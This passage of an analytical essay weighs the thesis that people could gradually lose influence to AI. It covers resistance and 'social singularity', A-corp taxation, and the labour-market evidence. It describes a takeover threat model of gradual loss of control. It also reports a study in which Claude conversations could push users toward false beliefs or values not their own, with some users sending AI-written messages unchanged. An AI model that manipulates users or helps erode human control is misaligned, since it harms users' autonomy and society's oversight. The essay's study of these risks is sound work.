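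Slow disasters may also attract less attention than sudden ones. Bostrom warned in 2002 of a "good-story bias", which leads people to overestimate dangers that would make a good film and neglect duller ones. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that many people in the AI safety debate have too narrow an idea of how a catastrophe could come about. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that leading AI companies typically base their tests on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is not on that list and would be hard to add, because a company can test whether its model can write a computer virus but not what will happen to a country when every employer uses such models.

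In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers. He argues that both accounts describe feedback that makes a problem worse but none that restrains it. History suggests that people fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects a conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost their work or independence to it.

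Jedlička also argues that beliefs about AI can change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction that AI will take control can instead prove false because it frightens people into preventing it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before very powerful AI exists.

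Resistance could greatly change the result of the earlier calculation. If each percentage point of influence that people lost provoked enough opposition to win back half a point, an initial loss of 10 percent would settle at about 7 percent instead of growing to 20. Jedlička is right that an account of gradual disempowerment needs to explain why this wouldn't happen. Kulveit and colleagues offer part of an explanation, since they expect AI-assisted security forces to be able to contain a revolt.

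His examples also partly support them. The Luddites did not stop the power loom. The screenwriters could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts and could not adequately replace the writers. A strike by workers nobody needs achieves very little. If the second of the six claims is right, resistance will be most effective early, before people have lost much, which is also when they have the least reason to resist. Jedlička concedes that the process might continue for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that governments might suppress the revolt and become more secure.

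He adds that AI will spread at different speeds in different places. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, China's government controls its economy tightly, and the United States has preferred voluntary rules. This makes it less likely that people will lose power everywhere at once, at least at first. But selection between societies also depends on such differences. They are more reassuring if protecting people puts a country at little disadvantage, or if other countries copy the ones where life is best.

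### Are votes and taxes enough?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of company, the A-corp, that would give AI agents a legal identity so that courts could hold someone responsible for what the agents do. One objection is that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth and speed up human disempowerment. The reply is that AI will become a larger part of the economy in any case, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate it. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Human workers may choose more leisure when taxes make work pay less, but an AI may have no clear notion of leisure, so taxing A-corps might do less harm than taxing human workers.

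Bostrom feared that competition would produce workers with no use for leisure, but here such workers make his remedy cheaper. The reply assumes that votes will keep their force, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The government of an oil state may be able to ignore its citizens even if they can vote, and a tax on A-corps would also make the government depend on them for revenue. It would be safer to give people shares in the companies or a legal right to part of the income while their votes still count, although a later government could take these away too.

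### Is displacement already happening?

The best evidence about decisions comes from people's use of chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some severe cases, Claude wrote an entire personal message, which the user then seemed to send unchanged.

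Even if only one conversation in 2,000 were severe, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases each day. The study also found that the problem had become more common over time, and that users rated these conversations higher than others. This supports the reader's warning that an AI could satisfy people's immediate wishes without serving their interests. But the study measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show that people are losing influence over society.

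*Who's in Charge?* also suggests how the two could be connected. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. A lawyer may therefore lose her clients first to another lawyer who lets AI make more of the decisions. As people lose their places in important institutions, they also lose opportunities to act on their values there.

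Evidence about jobs is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records from after generative AI came into wide use. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. But Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT was released.

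Both findings could be true, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. It is harder to tell how much of their loss AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic, so they might have cut back on junior staff anyway. Both studies predate the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

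Even large job losses would not confirm the thesis by themselves, because displaced workers might find other work, as they have after earlier waves of automation, and labour's share of income might hold up. A lasting fall in that share would be much stronger evidence if governments also drew less of their revenue from workers and gave them less attention. Jedlička observes that the political effects of layoffs may depend more on what the public blames than on the true cause. People who blame AI may organize against it even if they lost their jobs because of high interest rates.
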